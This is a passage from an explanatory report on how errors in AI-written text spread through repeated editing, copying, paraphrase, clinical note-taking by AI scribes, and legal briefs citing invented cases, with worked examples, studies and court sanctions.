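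Errors also build up when one model edits the same document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of opposite tasks, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. A perfect model would end up with the original document. The table shows how similar the documents from the three best models, which date from spring 2026, still were to the originals. The last column shows the similarity calculated by assuming that every pair of edits did proportionally as much damage as the first.

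| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |

The documents kept getting worse, but more slowly than the simple multiplication predicts. The damage also depended heavily on the type of document. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models did essentially none. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) similarly found that news articles became more distorted the more times models translated them back and forth.

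### What knowing the origin is worth

In an illustrative batch of 1,000 documents, an AI drafted 400, and 8% of those contain an error. People wrote the other 600, and 2% of those contain an error. In total, 32 + 12 = 44 documents, or 4.4% of the batch, contain an error.

The hospital has time to check 400 documents, and its checkers catch 80% of the errors in the documents they check. If the AI drafts are labeled, the checkers can concentrate on them and catch about 26 errors, which leaves 1.8% of all documents wrong. Without labels, they pick 400 documents at random and catch about 14 errors, which leaves 3.0% wrong. To get down to 1.8% without labels, they would have to check 727 documents, 327 more than with labels.

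The label would be just as useful if the AI made fewer errors than people, because the checkers could then concentrate on the human documents. It is useless for deciding what to check only if the error rates are the same. The hospital also has to know roughly what the rates are, which requires a sampling audit like the one described earlier.

### When copies look like confirmation

A doctor who finds the same diagnosis in two documents will probably be more confident in it than if she had found it in one. Suppose she starts with even odds, and each document alone favours the diagnosis by 9 to 1. If the two authors examined the patient independently, the odds multiply to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If the second author copied the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1, or 90%. A doctor who mistakes the copy for a second opinion will therefore put the chance of a wrong diagnosis at 1.2% when it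 is 10%.

Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent, such as two specialists who examine a patient separately but rely on the same scan. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight three agreeing reports deserve if each is 65% reliable. For a claim that starts at even odds, these weights imply an 86% probability of being true if the reports err independently, 74% if the correlation between the reports is 0.3, 69% if it is 0.6, and 65% if they are copies.

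Language models can treat copies of a claim as independent confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false news reports about invented people, so that the models couldn't rely on their training data. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 64% to 76%, which wasn't statistically significant, but the model accepted all the claims when the three reports were worded differently. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

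The result for different wording is worrying because AI makes rewording easy. Metales and colleagues also tested software that looks for similar text. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten.

Several AI agents can also amount to one source without copying each other, because models often make the same errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that sharing a document collection or a tool can have the same effect.

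Telling a model to count each source only once doesn't reliably solve the problem. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases where reports from the same source erred independently, and their answers got worse because they ignored useful evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in these cases, but better when the reports were copies. Similarly, three blood tests from one laboratory are worth more to a doctor than one test, but less than tests from three laboratories.

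### How "possibly" disappears

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often sentences from radiology reports express more certainty after an AI model paraphrases them. In one example, a report said that an enlarged space behind the breastbone could be due to chronic lung disease, among other things, and the model Qwen3 attributed the space to the disease without any qualification. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the paraphrasing, 20% of sentences expressed more certainty than the original after one paraphrase and 40% did after five.

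Those percentages probably overstate the problem in ordinary reports, because the researchers made sure half of the sentences contained words such as "suggests". When models rewrote the whole findings section of a report, certainty changed in only about 2–5% of sentences, though this measurement is less well tested. One model, Llama 3.3, weakened claims in the radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. When the instructions included preserving meaning and certainty, the share of sentences from scientific papers whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40%.

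Losing qualifiers makes a record less reliable even if nobody adds a false statement. In a hypothetical patient file with 100 statements, ten are marked "unconfirmed", and 40% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the other 90. If each round of copying removes a fifth of the remaining marks, about half are gone after three rounds, and the error rate among the unmarked statements has doubled to about 4%.

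In software, the doubt may never reach the next system. Suppose an AI reads the income on a blurred payslip as probably £3,100 but possibly £8,100. The loan form has room for one number, so the credit model receives £3,100, just as it would from a clear payslip. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this confidence laundering. In their experiments, every model they tested was less overconfident when it received a signal of the earlier system's uncertainty. They argue that a single confidence score isn't enough, because it doesn't show why the earlier system was unsure. For the payslip, a note that the first digit is illegible would be more useful than "60% confident", because the loan officer would then know to ask for a clearer copy.

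### When AI text becomes a source

AI-written text also enters the records from which later systems learn or retrieve information. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an AI drafts each new patient summary partly from older summaries. It gets 2% of claims wrong by itself, and it takes a share *r* of its claims from the older summaries and the rest from new tests and examinations. If nobody corrects the old errors, the error rate *e* eventually settles at

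*e* = 0.02 / (1 − 0.98*r*)

The error rate settles at 3.9% if half of the claims come from older summaries, and reaches 17% if 90% do. New evidence keeps the rate from rising indefinitely, so the hospital should make sure the AI goes back to original test results whenever possible.

Training shows a similar pattern. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained several generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. The models got steadily worse, but they declined much less when each generation also trained on 10% of the original human-written data.

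Removing copied reports before a system learns from them can reduce the number of false claims it accepts. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and had models decide which claims a learning system should accept. When phi4 was given every report, it accepted 57–67% of the false claims. When it was given only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by plain copying, 14% of those spread by rewriting and 34% of those spread by rewriting with invented details. The method doesn't work against outlets that agree on a lie and write their own reports.

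Correcting the original entry isn't enough if copies of it remain in other documents. If a hospital deletes a false penicillin allergy from a patient's file, three later summaries may still mention it, and an AI that searches the file will find three documents that agree. To correct them all, the hospital needs to know which summaries were based on the false entry.

### What should travel with an output

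The next reader can judge an output much better if it comes with a short record of:

- who or what produced it, including the model version;
- the sources it used, and which of those an AI wrote;
- which claims somebody checked, who checked them and how;
- which claims nobody checked.

A discharge letter could carry a three-sentence note on its origin and checks: "Model A, version 3.2, drafted this letter from the ward notes of 4 May. Dr Okafor compared the drug list with the pharmacy record. Nobody has checked the family history." A general statement such as "reviewed by a doctor" is worse, because the family doctor may assume the review covered everything.

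Structured handoffs seem to help AI systems. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, chains of models with clear roles and accountable handoffs were more accurate and stable, while chains without them did worse than a single competent model.

But the information is sometimes lost at the next step, even when it is written in the text instead of attached to the file. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the checking software attached a correction to each false figure it caught. In 32.7% of these cases, the next agent removed the false figure but didn't pass on the correct one.

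Whether AI systems use such a record depends on the model. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three identical reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of the false claims to accepting none. A table of the reports' sources worked almost as well. The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of the claims when the reports were worded differently.

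A false record of an output's origin can also do harm. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing confirmed the claim.

People may want this information without always reading it. For *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 24 people, including pregnant women, new mothers, midwives and doulas, about an AI tool for questions on pregnancy. They concluded that people need to be able to inspect why a tool is trustworthy instead of just being assured that it is. Doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did seem to use reliability signals, but these appeared beside each recommendation, and nobody had copied the text from one record to another.

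Incomplete labels can be useful if readers know that they are incomplete. In the example with 1,000 documents, suppose half of the AI drafts lose their labels. The hospital can check the 200 drafts that are still labelled and another 200 documents chosen at random from the rest, which leaves 2.6% of documents wrong. If it instead assumes that people wrote all the unlabelled documents and stops after the first 200 checks, 3.1% remain wrong. That is slightly more than if none of the documents had labels and it had checked 400 of them.

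## Healthcare: from the consultation to the patient record and beyond

Many patient records now begin with an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Suppose a patient with diabetes tells her doctor that she stopped taking metformin in March, but the scribe writes "continues metformin". Anyone with the recording could find this mistake in a minute, but if the recording is gone a year later, it may be impossible to show what she said.

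### One note, from the microphone to the next AI system

Practice varies between hospitals and vendors, but a note's path looks roughly like this:

| Step | What a checker could compare | What usually remains | Is the AI's role visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The audio with the patient's and doctor's memories | Often nothing after days or weeks | Yes |
| Transcript | The transcript with the audio | Varies; it may disappear with the audio | Yes |
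| Draft | The draft with the transcript or audio | Varies; the vendor may hold it outside the record | Yes |
| Signature | The signed note with the draft | The signed note | Often not afterwards |
| Patient record | The note with pharmacy data, tests and older notes | The signed note, for years | Only if the hospital labels it |
| Discharge letter | The letter with the record | The letter | Rarely |
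| Billing code | The code with the signed note | The code and the claim | No |
| Next clinician | The letter with what the patient says now | A new note | Rarely |
| Next AI system | Its summary with the stored notes | The summary | Only if earlier labels survived |

Hospitals and vendors generally decide by contract how long to keep the audio. They have good reasons to delete it early, because a leaked consultation could do real harm. But the audio is the only complete evidence of what the patient said. Without it, a checker who doubts the metformin entry needs evidence from outside the consultation. Pharmacy data might show that the patient hasn't collected any tablets since March. If the scribe had instead left out a symptom that she mentioned only in the consultation, there might be no such evidence.

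A hospital that wants to audit its AI scribe must sample the recordings before the vendor deletes them. Listening to recordings of 300 visits, at 20 minutes each, takes 100 hours.

AI scribes can copy an interpreter's errors into the patient record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes in simulated visits with 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 were errors in interpreting the patient's words, and the scribes carried over eight and ten of these, respectively. The doctor could therefore read a note that matches the interpreter's words but misstates what the patient said. Someone who speaks the patient's language could find these errors in the audio.

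The AI's role is often no longer visible once the doctor signs the note. The metformin entry then looks like any other statement by a doctor. A coder may use it to add the billing code for long-term use of oral diabetes drugs, and an insurer who compares the code with the note will find that they match.

A note can also mislead the next doctor by omitting important details, even if everything in it is true. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, describe a hypothetical 34-year-old woman who takes the contraceptive pill and develops a blood clot in her lung after a long flight. The AI shortens her history to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." The next doctor may never learn about the flight or the pill, which matter when deciding how long to treat her and what contraception to recommend.

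Smith and Judeh want hospitals to review high-risk records just before billing, when they are almost complete and the evidence is often still recoverable. They also want hospitals to keep the AI's drafts, the doctor's edits and links to the evidence. Their affiliations include a documentation company, which could gain from more reviews. A review before billing may come too late for the patient, and Smith and Judeh accept that checking at the bedside is better when a note affects immediate treatment.

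### How often scribes omit or invent something

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Doctors rated 356 draft notes from their own visits, usually within hours. They relied on memory and didn't compare the drafts with recordings.

In 2025, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians compare 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts, sentence by sentence. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also used video. The AI scribe recorded simulated medication histories, and the researchers compared each item with a human scribe's version.

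| Study | Omissions | Invented or wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 18% of notes | Hallucinations in 11.5% of notes; misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3% |
| Asgari | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Vision-enabled scribe | 10 of 2,160 items (0.5%) | 36 of 2,160 items (1.7%) |

The percentages aren't comparable because they measure different things. Asgari's 1.47% corresponds to 191 hallucinations across 450 notes. If each was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained one. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.47% to a hospital that cares about the share of notes affected. *Beyond human ears*, a review of scribe risks, warns that reported hallucination rates of 1–3% depend on how researchers define a hallucination.

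Hallucinations were rarer than omissions in the first two studies, but more often serious. In Taylor's pilot, doctors gave 22% of hallucinations one of the top two ratings for potential harm, compared with 11% of omissions. In Asgari's study, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major errors. Most of the major errors there were still omissions, because omissions were much more common. Taylor's doctors may also have missed some omissions, since noticing one meant remembering something that wasn't on the page.

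Overall, 5.3% of Taylor's drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included a false statement that a patient had diabetes, and another an instruction to start aspirin that the doctor had not planned. Doctors made no edits to 14.9% of the notes with available data. If those notes had serious errors at the same 5.3% rate, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The real number could be lower, because doctors probably left the best drafts alone, or higher, because the doctors who rated the 356 drafts may have missed some serious errors.

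Some mistakes are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. But the same clinic also found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had talked about cancer treatment, and a later reader would have had no reason to doubt that line. In the video study, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

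Records written by clinicians aren't complete either. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. But when Williams and colleagues compared discharge narratives for 100 hospital stays in a 2025 study, they found an average of 2.9 errors in the AI versions and 1.8 in the doctors'. Reviewers rated the overall quality about the same.

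### An error rate that buyers couldn't test

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' conditions for at least four large Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain what its advertised metrics meant and how it calculated them, or to base its claims on an independent auditor's findings.

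If the rate is per summary, supporting it with 95% confidence requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe hallucinations. No hospital could do this before buying the product, because at 20 minutes per summary it would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person.

A hospital could have disproved the claim by checking far fewer summaries. At a rate of one in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 summaries has only a 1% chance of containing even one severe hallucination, so finding two would be strong evidence against the claim. But the hospital would need to know what Pieces counted as severe, or the company could reply that the two errors weren't the kind it meant.

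Buyers of AI scribes face a similar difficulty. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* observes that independent validation is hard because the underlying models are proprietary, and it relied on providers who audited their own notes. Hospitals can still test the notes if they have something to compare them with.

### How VeriFact checks a summary against the record

For a discharge summary, hospitals can use the rest of the patient's record. *VeriFact (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025)* describes software that does this in four steps:

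1. A language model splits the summary into claims and the patient's notes into facts.
2. For each claim, a search retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions.
3. The model compares the claim with these facts, including who wrote each note and when.
4. It labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason.

In one example, an AI summary stated that doctors had intubated a man because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact found nursing notes showing that the intubation was for a procedure, and labelled the claim "not supported".

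Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians judged each statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that pace, one clinician would need 73 minutes to check a short summary with 30 claims, probably longer than it would take to write.

VeriFact matched the clinicians' final labels on 88.8% of individual claims in AI-written summaries and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician, but the comparison favours the software because most of the final labels came from a majority vote, which removes many individual errors. The clinicians' figures are based on individual judgements, which still contain those errors.

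If there were only two labels and the clinicians' mistakes were independent, two clinicians who were each right on 94% of claims would agree on about 89% of them. Agreement of 88.5% could therefore mean that each clinician was right on about 94%, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. For whole sentences, the same calculation gives about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact.

High agreement is also easier to reach when most claims are correct. In the example summary, VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 claims "supported". If those labels were right, a checker that approved everything would score 90%. Doubtful claims are harder to judge, and the clinicians struggled with them too. When at least one clinician had marked an individual claim in an AI summary "not supported", agreement among the clinicians fell to 34%.

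VeriFact can't detect errors already in the record, because it treats the record as true. If an AI writes in the discharge letter that the diabetic patient takes metformin, VeriFact will find the signed clinic note and label the claim "supported". If a doctor corrects the letter to say that she stopped in March, VeriFact may label the correction "not supported". Even a later correction in the record may not help, since the search can still retrieve the old note.

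VeriFact also doesn't check for omissions. It is poorly suited to checking a fresh consultation note, because much of what a patient says in a visit isn't in the record yet. The scribe's audio is the better reference for those notes.

### When AI-written notes train the next model

Developers also train medical models on patient records. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when earlier models write those records. They trained a model on real clinical text, had it write new text, and trained the next generation only on that text. Each generation started from the same base model.

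After four rounds on radiology reports, the vocabulary had fallen from about 12,000 words to 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports. The models' false reassurance rate tripled to 40%. Doctors who didn't know which generation they were reading judged the documentation clinically useless after two generations.

Ordinary quality measures could miss the damage. In one set of eye clinic notes, terms for types of glaucoma became much rarer over the generations, while the number of different words more than tripled. The new words were mostly irrelevant, but the increase looks like an improvement if only the variety of words is measured.

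The experiment's conditions were much harsher than those in a real hospital. After the first round, the models saw no human-written text, and no doctor corrected the notes between rounds. The models were also small. When He and colleagues mixed in real data and filtered out poor text, they preserved much more of the variety in findings, while adding more synthetic text didn't help. The results show that contamination could do serious damage, but the experiment didn't measure how much it has already done.

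*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet observed this harm at scale in clinical care, but proposes that hospitals attach a tamper-evident mark to every AI-assisted entry and keep a separate store of records written and verified by doctors without AI. Marking seems worth doing now, because hospitals can't easily reconstruct the origin of old notes. The separate store is harder to justify, because it would contain less and less recent medicine as AI scribes spread, and human-written notes contain errors too.

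### Why predictions are harder to check than notes

All the evidence needed to check a consultation note exists on the day of the visit, but it then starts to disappear. Hospitals often have to wait for the evidence needed to check a diagnosis or risk score, and some of it never arrives.

The interim analysis of MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, could show how many cancers the readers had found but not how many they had missed, because missed cancers only became known when they surfaced between screening rounds. For the completed trial, Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

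**Confirmed diagnoses for only some patients.** Suppose an AI flags 50 of 1,000 women, and biopsies find cancer in eight of them. The other 950 don't have a biopsy. If two of those 950 have cancer, the AI found 80% of the cancers, and if eight do, it found only half. An auditor who had only the biopsy results couldn't tell which was true.

Treatment can also change the outcome that the model predicted. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of dying without extra treatment. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and 15 die instead of 30, so the model looks as if it greatly overestimated the risk. If the developer retrains it on these outcomes, it will predict a 15% risk for similar patients, and doctors may withhold the treatment that lowered the risk.

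Caruana and colleagues described a similar case in 2015. A model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Those with asthma did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

A model can also appear to predict an illness that doctors already suspect. Sánchez cites a sepsis model, already in use, that scored 0.63 when outsiders tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that a widely used sepsis model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors usually order when they already suspect an infection.

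Hospitals can avoid part of the problem by running a new model silently at first, so that its predictions don't influence treatment. This shows how well it predicts outcomes under current care. To find out whether using it helps patients, hospitals need a trial that compares care with and without it.

### What American rules require

American law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. In short, the software must:

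- not analyse medical images or signals;
- display or analyse medical information;
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional;
- enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting the last condition by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A doctor who has two minutes to act may not be able to review much of this information.

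The condition concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors rarely review anything. The recommended information also describes the system more than any single recommendation. A doctor can read that a developer validated a risk score on 50,000 adults and still be unable to tell whether her patient's score is right. If the software shows her the potassium result behind a recommendation, she can at least check that result. An AI scribe that only writes up what people said makes no recommendation, and the FDA hasn't generally treated such tools as medical devices.

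A separate federal programme certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers had to provide detailed information about the AI systems and other predictive tools they supplied with certified software. Officials called this the "model card" requirement.

ONC, the federal health-IT office, has now dropped the duty to disclose this information and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The change is part of ONC's final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which came out on 28 October 2026 and mostly takes effect on 28 December. ONC gave up many of its other planned cuts, eliminating 14 certification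 criteria instead of 34.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility for the model cards in its proposal. Few doctors probably read the cards during a consultation, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a sepsis model could use its card to check whether the developer had tested the model on patients like the hospital's own.

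Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out. A hospital can require test results, a definition of each advertised error rate and notice of model changes in its contract. For a scribe, the hospital should also secure the right to compare a sample of drafts with the audio before the vendor deletes the recordings.

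## Law: from the research tool to the brief and the judgment

A citation to a published court decision gives its location. For example, "908 F.3d 49" means page 49 of volume 908 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes decisions of American appeals courts. A lawyer can turn to that page and usually tell within minutes whether the decision an AI tool cited is there. A doctor checking an AI scribe's note rarely has such a lasting record to compare it with.

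The check is also inexpensive. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes a free lookup tool from the Free Law Project, the non-profit that published the article. Developers can use a version that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on file.

Courts keep receiving briefs that cite invented cases, even though a lawyer who can't find a case can leave it out of her brief without proving that it doesn't exist.

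### Three rounds of AI review and no reading

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, in which lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

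A lawyer in a later New York case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, used more tools but made much the same mistake. Judge Failla's opinion describes the case in detail. The toy company Flycatcher had sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, who represented the seller Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, found that at least 13 of the cited cases didn't exist and that eight real ones didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted.

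MacMull emailed Feldman the list and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman promised corrections without giving a date and asked MacMull to check the new draft. Four days after his first email, MacMull told the court.

The judge ordered Feldman to explain why she shouldn't punish him. His response attributed a quotation to the *Mata* decision that came from a law firm's web article. In August he submitted another brief, which cited a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The citations he gave for it belonged to a criminal appeal and a dispute about pet shops. To prove that the case existed, Feldman sent a screenshot of a search result, but it showed a credit reporting case with almost the same name and a different citation. He had meant to cite another *Himmelstein* decision, which he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

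Under oath, Feldman said he had found cases through web searches and then put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. When the judge said a quarter of his cases were invented, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60. He also suggested that the AI reviews had introduced the errors. The judge didn't believe him, and said he would have broken the rules even if it were true, because he cited the cases without reading them. He said he hadn't had time to go to a bar association library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial legal databases.

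In February 2026 the judge found that Feldman had acted in bad faith and entered default judgment against his client, Affable, which therefore lost without a ruling on its defence. In October she ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, National Law Review reports. She had reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. That reduction implies an original claim of about $42,000 in fees, or some 73 hours of work if MacMull billed it all at the approved rate of $575 an hour, whereas Feldman could have looked up 60 citations in two hours at two minutes each.

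### Why lawyers skip a two-minute check

Some lawyers believe that a second pass by an AI system counts as a check. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found that seven quotations were still false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

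The barrister Matthew Lee, who has read hundreds of these decisions, doubts that the cases behind them have a single cause. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* mentions misunderstanding of the tools, poor supervision, pressure to produce something that looks authoritative and, at worst, possible attempts to mislead.

Fines may also be too small to deter lawyers from skipping checks. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the American cases in Charlotin's database and found a median of $3,000 among the 158 entries that involved a lawyer and a dollar amount. A lawyer who values her time at $575 an hour saves $1,150 by skipping two hours of checks, so the expected fine exceeds the saving only if her chance of having to pay $3,000 is above 38%. She also risks her reputation, her licence and her client's case, which should matter far more. But in another New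 York lawsuit, filings with invented citations continued after a $10,000 penalty and a disciplinary referral, according to National Law Review. The judge then awarded the defendants $85,056.

### A false citation that nobody could trace

In *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, a lawyer filed a brief that cited two cases that don't exist and quoted words no court had written. She denied using AI. After the hearing she wrote that she had "presumably copied and pasted" the passage from another brief months before, but couldn't find that brief.

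The court thought it plausible that she hadn't used AI, partly because the errors were few and mostly appeared in support of an undisputed point, the court's standard for reviewing the earlier decision. It admonished her publicly and imposed no other sanction.

If her account is right, the false cases had passed from one brief to another before they reached the court. Showing that they were false didn't require knowing where they came from, but without the earlier brief, nobody can find out who else copied from it. Lawyers often reuse passages on the standard of review, and opponents have little reason to read them closely when both sides agree on the standard.

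The government's lawyers also missed the false citations, and the court said this gave it pause, "albeit to a lesser degree". Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) notes that the court didn't create a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief. Judge Failla's fee award still gives lawyers a financial reason to do so.

Someone who reads an AI answer during an internet search may not think of themselves as using an AI research tool. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case in England's High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

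### When both sides cite invented cases

A court can't rely on one side to expose the other's false citations if both have stopped checking. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute in Mississippi over legal fees, both sides filed briefs with invented cases, and the judge raised the issue herself.

On each side, an out-of-state lawyer used AI without verifying the output, and a local lawyer was responsible for the filings under the court's rules. The local lawyers provided no second check. They signed the briefs without reviewing them and said they didn't know their colleagues had used AI, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*.

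In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and referred them for discipline. She fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each. She fined the other two $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from the district's cases for two years.

One of them argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases didn't exist. Mondaq's *All Lawyers In Action Removed From The Record For Misuse Of AI* reports that the judge considered this irrelevant to her failure to verify her sources. The argument would be stronger in medicine, where a correct dose is correct whatever source a doctor cites. A judge-made rule is law because courts have adopted it, so a lawyer who says a court did so needs a real decision. If another case supports the same rule, she should have cited it.

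### False authorities in court orders

Invented material does more harm once a judge adopts it. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case, relied on statements from four people who don't appear in the record and attributed phrases to the law that it doesn't contain. Wingate later said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and that the draft was mistakenly put on the public docket without the usual review.

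The corrected order still cited an appeals court decision that doesn't exist. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a local news site questioned that citation in the same month, but that it remained in the record. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out a later injunction in the case and ordered that a different judge take over. Wingate had removed the original order from the docket, and the appeals judges could examine it only because the state had attached a copy to another filing.

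False citations in a lawyer's draft can also end up in a court order. American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order for them to sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. When the wife appealed, the lawyer filed a brief citing more invented cases.

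A later lawyer who looks up such an order will find it, because the order is real. She will discover the false authority only if she also looks up the cases the judge cited. Otherwise, she may treat the order as independent support for an invented rule.

### What 2,184 cases can't show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The yearly number involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of October. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counted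 100 suspected and confirmed cases.

These figures don't show how often AI-assisted briefs contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such briefs lawyers file. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 2% cite an invented case. If they file 100,000 the next year and 1% cite one, the number of briefs citing invented cases rises from 200 to 1,000 even though the error rate has halved.

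The count also leaves out undetected cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three likely reasons for an undercount: many false citations go unnoticed, judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings aren't in the databases researchers search. The count can also be too high, because Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI.

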